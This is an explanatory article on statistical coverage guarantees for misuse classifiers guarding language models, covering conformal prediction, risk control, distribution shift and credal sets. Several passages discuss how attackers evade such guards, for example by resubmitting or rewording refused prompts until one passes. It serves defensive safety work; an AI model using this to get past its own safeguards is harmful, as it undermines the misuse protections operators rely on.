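# Coverage guarantees for misuse classifiers under distribution shift with unreliable uncertainty estimates

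## Misuse classifiers, their uncertainty estimates and the meaning of coverage

A misuse classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail model, scores how likely a prompt, a response, a whole conversation or an AI agent's action is to be harmful. Companies that offer large language models run these classifiers alongside the main model to keep people from using it for purposes such as weapons development, fraud and malware. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by an AI testing firm, separates input guards, which read the user's prompt before the main model answers, from output guards, which read the answer. An output guard can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking request. Some products use only one of the two types.

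Every misuse classifier makes mistakes, and its operator would like to limit how many. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that use a batch of labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the error rate within a stated limit on average, however poor the classifier's scores are. This guarantee requires the labelled examples to resemble the inputs the classifier receives later, which is unusually hard to ensure for misuse.

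### From a score to a decision

Shieldstral, an open-weights guard model with 3 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, is a simple case. The operator writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether the content promotes violence, and attaches the content. The model computes raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for the two possible answers, and *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report, defines the safety score as

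$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. The report counts scores of 0.5 or higher as violations, but nothing in the formula makes 0.5 the right threshold, and Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says users can set their own threshold on the continuous score.

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from the Qwen Team, has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application's policy one follows. An operator still has to turn that label into an action, so the model has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. Which mode scores better depends on whose labels are used for testing. The report compares them by F1 score, which combines how much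 harm a classifier catches with how many of its flags are right, here out of 100. On prompts from the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On the Aegis benchmark, it scored 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

A classifier's flag does not always lead to a refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a cascade at Anthropic in which one classifier screens all traffic and passes whatever looks suspicious, about a tenth of the traffic in one version, to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can have a low threshold because its false alarms only use extra computing time. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a request to the company's model Claude Fable 5 that triggers the biology classifier goes to Claude Opus 5, which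 has less biological capability, instead of being refused.

Some systems add human review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise it computes an uncertainty score, one minus the probability of the most likely label, and sends the prompt to review if that score is at least 0.45. It allows all other prompts. This rule can send prompts to review only if the classifier has more than two labels. With two labels, an uncertainty of at least 0.45 would require an unsafe score of at least 0.45, so the guard would already have refused the prompt.

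Streaming complicates the rule further. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) outputs a probability at every token (roughly, a word fragment) while the main model is still writing. A single threshold would fire on isolated spikes, and a rule that required a long run of high values would miss short harmful answers. HaloGuard therefore marks a response unsafe if two consecutive tokens pass one threshold or a single token passes a higher one, and the response keeps that label whatever follows. The system's error rate depends on both thresholds, the two-token requirement and the permanent label together.

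### Error rates, prediction sets and coverage

From here on, the task has two labels, benign and harmful. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of benign inputs that it blocks. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and the classifier blocks 80 of those along with 198 of the 9,900 benign ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is only 2%, but about 71% of the prompts it blocks (198 of 278) are benign.

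Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the benign and low-risk requests that it blocks out of caution, and says that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models in order to miss less. How an operator chooses the threshold affects what anyone can later claim about the classifier. In their first experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the classifiers would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. If almost none of those conversations concern weapons of mass destruction, this approximately fixes the false alarm rate but leaves the miss rate open. A guarantee against misuse requires the operator to fix the miss rate first and then find out how many benign users are refused as a result.

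Conformal guarantees apply to prediction sets, which are the sets of labels that a conformal method returns for each input. Here the set can be {benign}, {harmful}, both labels or empty. One natural policy is to pass an input if its set is {benign}, block it if the set is {harmful}, and send it to review otherwise. A set has both labels when the classifier cannot rule out either one, and it is empty when neither label fits the calibration examples. The set covers the input if it contains the true label.

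Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define marginal coverage as

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X$ is a new input, $Y$ its true label, $C(X)$ the prediction set and $\alpha$ the error rate that the user has chosen. The probability is an average over inputs and also over the calibration sets that the operator might have happened to draw. For misuse this is a very weak promise. In the example above, a method that returned {benign} for every prompt would have 99% marginal coverage and would miss every attack.

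Class-conditional coverage removes that escape by requiring the same probability within each class:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for } y = \text{benign and } y = \text{harmful}.$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) illustrates class-conditional coverage with a medical classifier that should be right 95% of the time on patients with cancer and 95% of the time on patients without. In misuse detection, suppose the operator blocks or holds for review every input whose prediction set contains the label harmful. If reviewers make no mistakes and inputs with empty sets pass, the miss rate equals one minus the coverage of the harmful class. Coverage of the benign class limits false alarms less tightly, because a benign prompt whose set contains both labels counts as covered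 but is still stopped.

Even this leaves room for failures to cluster. A classifier could catch 95% of harmful prompts overall while missing most of those about biological weapons, if such prompts are rare among the harmful ones. Conditional coverage would exclude that. It requires

$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

for each particular input $x$. Angelopoulos and Bates explain the gap with a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B: a method that always covers group A and never covers group B has 90% marginal coverage. Equal coverage in both groups would still fall short of conditional coverage, which has to hold for the individual person, or here for the individual prompt.

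The calibration set is the labelled examples used to set the threshold. The classifier must not have seen these examples in training, because its scores on training data would overstate its accuracy. "Calibrated" means something different when it describes a score, as when Mistral calls Shieldstral's score calibrated. A score is calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 10% of the inputs that score 0.10 are harmful. One can measure this property of a classifier, but conformal methods do not rely on it.

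They do rely on exchangeability. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the calibration examples and $Z_{n+1}$ the deployment example, each consisting of an input and its label. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the standard definition, that a sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. If 1,000 calibration prompts and one live prompt are exchangeable and someone shuffles them together, nobody can pick out the live one better than by guessing at random. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the theory doesn't require independence. For example, prompts that an operator draws at random without replacement from a single archive are exchangeable but not independent.

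### Doubt about the label and doubt about the probability

A classifier may give a prompt a 10% probability of being harmful because the prompt's label really does vary. Annotators who apply the same policy disagree about borderline requests, and identical words can come from a researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic mentions that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, so the text of a question about such components is not enough to determine its label. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi et al., 2025) models this by assuming that each input $x$ has a true label distribution $p(\cdot \mid x)$, from which the observed label is drawn at random. Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the label that remains even when this distribution is known, and more training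 data would not reduce it.

The classifier only estimates the true distribution, however, and the estimate may be off because the prompt is unlike anything in the training data. This uncertainty about the right probability is called epistemic uncertainty, and better data can reduce it. A single number cannot express it. BanglaVeilGuard's uncertainty score has this limitation because the method computes it from one predicted distribution. A prompt that splits experienced annotators evenly can therefore get the same score as a prompt in an unfamiliar dialect.

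Two richer kinds of estimate are meant to express the difference. For example, an ensemble of five separately trained classifiers might assign one prompt probabilities of harm of 3%, 6%, 9%, 12% and 20%.

- A single probability keeps only the average, 10%.
- A credal set is a set of candidate label distributions. With two labels it reduces to an interval for the probability of harm, here from 3% to 20%, with no claim about which value inside it is likelier.
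- A second-order distribution puts weights on the candidates. One choice with the same average is the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, which places about 81% of its weight between 3% and 20%, 11% below and 8% above.

A Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 180 also has an average of 10%, but almost all of its weight lies between 5% and 15%. Both distributions give the same chance that this prompt is harmful, because that chance is just the average. The difference between them matters when someone wants to know how far to trust the 10%.

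Suppose the operator wants 90% conditional coverage for this prompt and considers returning {benign}. If the true probability of harm is 10%, that set contains the true label 90% of the time, which just meets the target. Under the credal interval, its coverage could be anywhere from 80% to 97%, so to guarantee 90%, the operator has to add the label harmful at least some of the time. Under the Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, {benign} has about a 58% probability of meeting the target.

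All of this assumes that the richer estimate is right. Javanmardi and colleagues call a credal set valid if it contains the true label distribution, and they regard validity for every input as unrealistic. Five classifiers trained on the same data can all be wrong about the same prompt. If 40% of the people who send this prompt mean harm, the interval from 3% to 20% is wrong, and its width doesn't show the error. A second-order distribution can be wrong in the same way while looking more precise.

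Validity is also hard to check, because an ordinary calibration set contains one label per prompt, and a single label does not reveal a probability. First-order calibration data, which pairs each input with a distribution over labels, would help. In practice, that distribution usually comes from the votes of many annotators. Votes capture disagreement over the policy, but they capture the mix of intentions behind a prompt only as well as annotators can guess it. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label does not distinguish doubt due to a contestable prompt from doubt due to poor models. The Qwen Team produced it largely by training some models to be strict and others to be permissive, then marking the examples on which they disagreed, which can happen for either reason.

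### How deployment comes to differ from calibration

A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the calibration and deployment data, and it breaks exchangeability. The standard types of shift differ in which part of the distribution stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease classifier calibrated on equal numbers of infant and adult scans, then used where 95% of patients are adults. With a misuse classifier, users might start to write in slang, switch languages or paste in long documents, but any given prompt would be as harmful as before. The assumption covers only the true labels, so the classifier's scores on the new prompts may still be very inaccurate.

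Label shift changes the proportion of each class but not the distribution of inputs within it. A wave of attacks fits this description if harmful prompts become much more common but look like the old ones. The miss rate at a fixed threshold then stays the same, but a given score corresponds to a different probability of harm. If harmful prompts rise from 1% to 10% of traffic, for example, an ambiguous prompt that used to have a 10% probability of being harmful now has a 55% probability by Bayes' rule. The policy hasn't changed, but the same wording now comes from malicious users more often.

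In a joint shift, both the traffic and the correct labels for it change. A policy change is the clearest example. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier to exempt benign uses, then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Some old labels are wrong under the new rules, and the traffic is likely to change too, as people who had given up on asking about their lab results come back. Retraining also changes the scores, so a threshold from the old classifier has no particular meaning for the new one. With a model like Shieldstral, an operator can cause the same changes in an afternoon without retraining, by rewording the question the model is given.

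These categories come from fields such as medicine, where patients do not try to cause errors, whereas people attacking a misuse classifier choose their inputs in response to it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that adversaries will develop new attacks against defences that used to work, and Anthropic says that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology as ordinary research. An average error rate poorly describes what such people face, because they can try repeatedly. At a miss rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and can then send variations on the one that worked. Next month's harmful inputs therefore depend partly on which inputs the threshold lets through this month, and no calibration set collected beforehand can capture that dependence.

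The operator of a misuse classifier therefore has labelled examples from the past and uncertainty estimates (probabilities, credal intervals or second-order distributions) that are only roughly right. Traffic has changed since those examples were collected, partly because of the classifier. The central question is what miss rate the operator can still guarantee, under which assumptions, and how many benign requests would be wrongly flagged to achieve it.

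## What can be proved when calibration data match deployment

If the labelled examples and the next prompt are exchangeable, two related methods give a threshold with a proven limit on error. Split conformal prediction limits how often the prediction set leaves out the true label, and conformal risk control limits the average of a more general loss.

### Split conformal prediction and the rank argument

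Split conformal prediction is the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It keeps the calibration set separate from the data that trained the classifier. The operator chooses a conformal score $s(x, y)$, which is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ poorly. If a guard gives prompt $x$ a harm score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, a natural choice is $s(x, \text{harmful}) = 1 - g(x)$ and $s(x, \text{benign}) = g(x)$. The operator computes $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ for each of the $n$ calibration examples, sorts the results and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff $\hat q$, where

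$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

To see why this works, let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the new input paired with its true label. The operator cannot compute it, because the label is unknown, but the argument only needs it to exist. The $n+1$ examples are exchangeable and $s$ is a fixed function, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable as well. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at or below $\hat q$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores are smaller, which means that its rank is at most $k$. Therefore

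$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding $k$ up adds less than $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage. If $k$ is larger than $n$, there is no $k$-th score, so the method returns every label.

Tied scores can only raise coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* bounds the excess by the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. This probability is negligible for a continuous score but not for a coarse one. Suppose a guard outputs only safe, controversial or unsafe, as Qwen3Guard does, and marks 10% of harmful prompts as safe. Blocking all controversial and unsafe prompts still misses 10% of harmful prompts, so an operator who wants to miss at most 5% has to block everything. Breaking ties at random would help a little, but the operator would still have to block half of all prompts marked safe.

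### Conformal risk control

Some failures are a matter of degree. An AI agent might attempt ten harmful actions in one session, of which the guard stops seven. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the guarantee to losses of this kind. Let $\lambda$ measure how cautious the system is, so that the guard blocks anything with $g(x) \ge 1-\lambda$, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on example $i$. The method, CRC for short, requires the following:

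- The $n$ calibration losses and the new one are exchangeable.
- Each loss never rises as $\lambda$ increases, and is continuous from the right.
- No loss exceeds a known bound $B$, and at the most cautious setting every loss is at most $\alpha$.

With $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ as the average calibration loss, the operator uses the least cautious setting that passes a slightly tightened test:

$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}.$$

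The result is $E[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)] \le \alpha$. If the operator could also see the new example's loss, they could find $\lambda^*$, the least cautious setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The order of the examples does not affect $\lambda^*$, so by exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of them, and its expected loss at $\lambda^*$ is at most $\alpha$. The formula for $\hat\lambda$ replaces the unseen loss with its worst possible value, $B$, so any setting that passes the formula's test would also pass with the true loss. Therefore $\hat\lambda$ is at least as cautious as $\lambda^*$, and because extra caution cannot raise the loss, the same bound holds at $\hat\lambda$.

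If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the test becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, and CRC reduces to split conformal prediction. CRC is also not very conservative, since for independent, non-negative losses that have no jump at any setting fixed in advance, the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$. In one of the paper's experiments, a model marked tumour pixels in medical images, and the loss was the share of tumour pixels it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

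An ordinary threshold satisfies the second condition, because lowering it never lets a blocked prompt through. HaloGuard's two-threshold rule also satisfies it if the operator lowers both thresholds together and measures misses on whole responses. The condition can fail when people review flagged prompts, because a lower threshold might send them so many that they miss attacks they would otherwise have caught. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which the formula gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever the target.

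One repair for non-monotone losses is to replace each loss with the highest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This keeps the guarantee but can make the system very conservative. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss, which inflates the losses less but is guaranteed to work only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps: monotonicity makes the chosen threshold stable when one example is added, and that stability controls the risk. Other ways of showing stability can therefore replace monotonicity.

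### Why poor scores do not break the guarantee

Neither proof requires $g(x)$ to be accurate, because the rank argument works for any fixed function of the input and label. An operator could rank prompts by a single probability, by the upper end of a credal interval or by the average of a second-order distribution. If the interval is too narrow or the probability is far too low, the calibration scores have the same fault, and the cutoff computed from them compensates for it.

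Unreliable scores make the prediction sets less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise and the prediction sets are random collections of labels, just large enough to reach the coverage target. A misuse classifier that used such scores and had a 5% miss rate would block 95% of benign prompts as well as 95% of harmful ones.

In less extreme cases, the guard can also stop many benign prompts. Suppose that, on some scale, the harm scores of benign and harmful prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. At a miss rate of 5%, the guard stops 0.9% of benign prompts if the centres are four standard deviations apart, 8.8% if they are three apart and 36% if they are two apart. The guarantee on misses is the same in all three cases, so only the false alarm rate distinguishes the better guard.

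The proof requires the operator to fix the score without looking at the calibration examples. In an exercise in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook, a user chooses whichever of two models makes smaller errors on the calibration set, then calibrates that model on the same data. Coverage is no longer guaranteed, because the calibration examples influenced the choice and the new example did not. The same would happen if an operator of a guard like Shieldstral kept rewording the policy question until the calibration results looked good, so the operator has to use a separate set of examples to refine the wording.

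### An example with 499 harmful prompts

Suppose an operator has 499 harmful prompts for calibration and wants a miss rate of at most 5%. The operator may allow 24 misses among them, because (24 + 1)/500 = 0.05. The operator sorts the 499 harm scores and sets the threshold at the 25th lowest. The guard blocks every prompt that scores at or above the threshold, so it misses the 24 calibration prompts below it.

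The extra 1 stands for the next prompt, which might be a miss. Without it, an operator with 500 harmful calibration prompts would allow 25 misses, exactly 5%, and the expected miss rate on new harmful prompts would be 26/501, or 5.2%. The correction matters more for small sets. With 19 harmful prompts, the operator can allow no misses, and with 18, the operator must block everything to meet the 5% target. Meeting a 1% target without blocking everything requires at least 99 harmful prompts.

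The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that the operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and it may contain unusually easy or difficult attacks. If the prompts are independent draws from one distribution and scores do not tie, the true miss rate of the resulting threshold follows a Beta distribution with parameters 25 and 475. Its mean is 5%, and its standard deviation is

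$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{501}} \approx 0.0097,$$

or about one percentage point. In nine cases out of ten the true miss rate is between about 3.5% and 6.7%. It exceeds 5% in nearly half of cases, and the operator cannot tell from the calibration data whether this is one of them.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that unmodified split conformal prediction limits this variation. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) restates his bound and describes the chance of a significantly higher error rate as vanishingly small. At this sample size, that is true only of large excesses. The chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% is far below 1%, but the chance that it exceeds 6% is about 15%.

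### Average and high-probability guarantees

An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months may want more than a good average. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, instead require

$$P\big(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R(\hat\lambda)$ is the true error rate of the chosen setting, and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of drawing a calibration set that gives too high a rate. Their method computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each setting. It then picks the least cautious setting from which the bound stays below $\alpha$ all the way to the most cautious one.

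For binary errors, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound. If a threshold's true miss rate were 5%, a sample of 499 harmful prompts would contain 18 or fewer misses with a probability of 8.8%, and 19 or fewer with a probability of 12.9%. An operator who wants 90% confidence that the true miss rate is no higher than 5% can therefore allow at most 18 misses, compared with 24 under CRC. The simplest version of Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper includes only as an illustration, would allow none.

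The table shows the trade-off in requiring more confidence, given 499 harmful prompts and a 5% target. The last column uses the bell curves above, with centres three standard deviations apart.

| Guarantee | Calibration misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Benign prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average (CRC) | 24 | 5.0% | 48% | about 9% |
| With 90% confidence | 18 | 3.8% | 9% | about 11% |
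| With 95% confidence | 16 | 3.4% | 4% | about 12% |
| With 99% confidence | 13 | 2.8% | 0.6% | about 14% |

For a classifier that guards against serious misuse, the second row seems well worth two more percentage points of false alarms, since the first row gives about an even chance that the target holds.

Statisticians have studied nearly the same problem under the name Neyman–Pearson classification, in which one kind of error must stay below a limit and the other should be as low as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) shows in a simulation that choosing a threshold whose observed error matches the target does not keep the true error below the target with high probability. The threshold must instead be set at a more cautious rank in the sorted scores. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) explains that the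 bound on the chance of exceeding the target depends only on that rank, the target and the number of held-out examples from the class whose error is limited. This again holds for any scoring method. The bound also implies a minimum sample size. Even if the threshold misses none of the held-out harmful prompts, 90% confidence in a 5% limit takes 45 of them, and 90% confidence in a 1% limit takes 230.

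Thresholds that interact require a more general method. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high at each candidate setting, and keeps the settings for which the calibration data reject it. Testing more settings raises the chance of a wrong rejection. With 100 candidate thresholds and 90% overall confidence, the standard Bonferroni correction would allow only 10 misses in the example. If the operator instead tests from the most cautious threshold downwards and stops at the first failure, no correction is necessary and the limit is 18 again.

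*Learn then Test* does not need a monotone loss, and it can limit several error rates at once. An operator could ask for a miss rate of at most 5% and a false alarm rate of at most 1%. If no setting passes both tests, the method returns none. That result is more informative than CRC's, because CRC can always fall back on blocking everything.

These high-probability guarantees assume independent draws from one distribution, which is stricter than exchangeability. Calibration sets for misuse often violate this assumption because red teams (people hired to attack a system) write many variations on one idea. If all 499 prompts are near-copies of a single attack, the threshold sits at roughly that attack's score, and an unrelated attack from the same source scores lower about half the time. The true miss rate is then near 50%, although the calculation still gives 5%. Even CRC's average guarantee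 fails here, since the new attack is not exchangeable with a batch of copies.

### Which error rate is bounded

The examples so far used only harmful prompts for calibration. Calibrating on a random sample of all traffic instead would guarantee only marginal coverage, which a guard can have while missing every attack.

Operators might instead limit the joint rate, the probability that a prompt is harmful and passes. It equals the harmful share of traffic multiplied by the miss rate. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, an operator can meet a 1% cap by passing everything. The following table compares that policy with a guard calibrated on harmful prompts, for 100,000 prompts of which 500 are harmful. The guard returns a single label for each prompt, and its scores follow the bell curves with centres three standard deviations apart.

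| | Pass everything | Guard with a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts passed | 500 | 25 |
| Benign prompts stopped | 0 | about 8,700 |
| Marginal coverage | 99.5% | about 91% |
| Joint rate (harmful and passed) | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 5% |

Both policies would meet a 90% target for marginal coverage and the 1% cap, and the useless one has better marginal coverage. An operator could get a 5% miss rate by setting a joint cap of 0.025%, but would need to know the harmful share in advance to choose that cap. If that share later rose to 5%, the same guard would have a joint rate of 0.25%, ten times the cap, even though it still missed only 5% of attacks.

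Calibrating on harmful examples alone avoids this problem. If all the examples are exchangeable, the harmful ones are also exchangeable among themselves, so a new harmful prompt is equally likely to take any rank among the harmful calibration prompts. The proof from the start of the section then applies within the class:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{harmful}) \le \alpha.$$

The harmful share of traffic does not appear in this argument, so the bound still holds under pure label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, point out that this requires no estimate of how the class proportions changed. In their three-class simulation, the shares went from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and ordinary conformal sets no longer reached their marginal coverage target. Only the rate at which harmful prompts get through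 stays fixed, so if harmful prompts become ten times as common, ten times as many get through.

Doing the same for benign prompts gives each class its own cutoff and its own guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that this makes prediction sets larger when the classes overlap. In the bell-curve example with 95% coverage for both classes, about 4% of prompts in each class get both labels if the centres are three standard deviations apart. At two standard deviations, about 31% do, which is more than most review teams could handle. At four, no prompt gets both labels, and about 4% get an empty set because their scores are unusual for either class.

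### What the guarantees leave out

None of these guarantees holds for a particular prompt. That would require conditional coverage, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove no method can usefully provide in general without further assumptions. Suppose a procedure had 95% coverage for every individual input under every possible distribution. Take any benign prompt $x$ and alter the distribution so that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, it produces $x$ with the label harmful. If no single prompt had positive probability before, $x$ is now always harmful when it occurs, so the procedure must include that label for $x$ at least 95% of the time. But a calibration set of size $n$ contains the added prompt with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, which can be made arbitrarily small. The procedure must therefore include the label for $x$ at least 95% of the time under the original distribution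 too, so a guard with this property would flag every benign prompt at least that often.

Strictly speaking, the theorem concerns continuous inputs, whereas prompts are discrete strings of characters. The operator could therefore calibrate separately for each prompt, but a 5% target would require at least 19 labelled copies of each one.

Guarantees for subgroups are easier to obtain if the operator defines the subgroups beforehand. Suppose 15 of the 499 harmful prompts concern biological weapons. The overall rule allows 24 misses, so the guard could miss all 15 and still satisfy it. Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates separately within each predefined group, would rule this out. But 15 examples are fewer than the 19 needed for a 5% target, so the guard would have to stop everything in the group, including questions from biology students. With 39 examples, it could allow one miss.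 Separate calibration doesn't help with groups that nobody identified in advance, or with prompts that someone picks out afterwards because they look interesting.

The guarantee also applies to one new prompt at a time. If $m$ harmful prompts are drawn independently from the calibration distribution, the textbook shows that the guard catches all of them with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^m$, and that this probability approaches the bound as the calibration set grows. To have a 95% chance of catching all of 100 harmful prompts, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.05%, which requires at least 1,950 harmful calibration prompts with no misses among them.

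Even that calculation assumes that attackers choose their prompts without using the classifier's responses. If they reword refused requests until one passes, the new prompt's rank among the calibration prompts is no longer uniform, so the rank argument does not apply.

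## What can be proved from credal sets and second-order estimates

No method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual prompt without further assumptions. One such assumption is that the prompt's credal set is valid, meaning that it contains the true probability of harm. If that probability certainly lies between 3% and 20%, an operator can choose a prediction set that meets the coverage target at every value in that range. The guarantee does not depend on how often people send the prompt, so a change in traffic alone would not break it. However, the usual methods of estimating credal sets do not guarantee that the sets are valid.

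### From an interval to a prediction set

In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, which they have revised since 2025, Javanmardi and colleagues turn credal sets into what they call Bernoulli prediction sets. Their method gives each label a probability of inclusion and then draws the labels independently. With two labels, let $b_B$ and $b_H$ be the chances of including benign and harmful. If the true probability of harm is $p$, the set contains the true label with probability $b_B(1-p) + b_H\,p$. For a credal interval from $l$ to $u$, the method looks for the smallest expected set whose coverage is at least $\lambda$ across the whole interval:

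$$\min_{b_B,\,b_H \in [0,1]} \; b_B + b_H \quad \text{subject to} \quad b_B(1-p) + b_H\,p \ge \lambda \;\text{ for } p = l \text{ and } p = u.$$

Checking the two ends of the interval for $p$ is enough because coverage is linear in $p$. With more than two labels, there is one constraint for each corner of the credal set. The objective and constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. For 90% conditional coverage, the operator sets $\lambda = 0.9$.

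If the probability that an input is harmful lies between 3% and 20%, always including the benign label gives 80% coverage at the upper end. Including the harmful label half the time raises this to the 90% target, since 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The expected set size is then 1.5 labels, the smallest that meets the constraint. An operator who kept only the average estimate, 10%, would return {benign} every time, because that set appears to reach 90% exactly. The linear program gives the same answer if the credal set contains only that one distribution. In that case, the program coincides with adaptive prediction sets, a standard method that adds labels from the most to the least probable until their total probability reaches the target.

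The table shows the coverage of both choices for different true probabilities of harm.

| True probability of harm | Coverage using the interval 3% to 20% | Coverage using the average, 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 98.5% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 90% | 80% |
| 35% | 82.5% | 65% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

At 35% the interval is invalid and the guarantee fails, but coverage falls gradually. For any interval whose upper end $u$ is between 10% and 50%, coverage at $\lambda = 0.9$ is $1 - 0.1\,p/u$, so the shortfall depends on the ratio of $p$ to $u$.

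Conditional coverage does not limit the miss rate, however. In every row of the table, half of the people who send this prompt with bad intent get a set without the label harmful. A prompt whose interval ends at or below 10% never gets that label. If all prompts were like that, a guard could have 90% coverage on each and still miss every attack. To catch 95% of the malicious senders of the example prompt, the operator would need $\lambda = 0.99$, and the guard would then stop 95% of the benign senders too, because both send the same text. Because the set is drawn at random, someone who sends the prompt five times at $\lambda = 0.9$ has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once, unless the operator reuses the first draw.

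For any interval that contains 50% in its interior, the linear program's solution is to include each label with a probability of 90%, regardless of the interval's endpoints. The resulting set has 90% coverage at every prompt and under every distribution, but an operator could produce it without reading the prompt, so it is as useless for detecting misuse as random scores. It still gives a minimum standard for two-label tasks, since a method that promises 90% conditional coverage should need fewer than 1.8 labels on average.

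### Ways to build a credal set

The simplest credal set comes from an ensemble of separately trained classifiers and contains every mixture of their predictions. Credal ensembling, the method that Javanmardi and colleagues used in their main experiments, discards the members furthest from the average before forming this set. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) describes two related methods. The credal wrapper records the highest and lowest probability that an ensemble gives each class, and credal deep ensembles consist of networks that each output upper and lower probability bounds. The paper's own method needs only one trained model and shifts its raw scores to find the range of probabilities that remain plausible.

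An ordinary ensemble tends to give ranges that are too narrow. Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, point out that separately trained networks cluster around the model that fits the data best. They define plausibility explicitly instead. The likelihood $L(h)$ of a model $h$ is the probability it gives to the observed training labels, and its relative likelihood is

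$$\gamma(h) = \frac{L(h)}{L(h^{\text{ML}})},$$

where $h^{\text{ML}}$ is the best-fitting model. The credal set contains the predictions of all models whose relative likelihood is above a chosen threshold.

In their coin example, ten tosses of a fair coin give six heads, so the best estimate is 60%. The true value, 50%, has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. A threshold of 0.8 includes it but gives a wider interval. For neural networks, Löhr and colleagues approximate the set by stopping the training of different ensemble members at different relative likelihoods. They also initialise each member to give one class a probability near 1, varying the class between members, so that the set begins wide and shrinks during training. A lower threshold makes validity more likely, but no particular threshold guarantees it.

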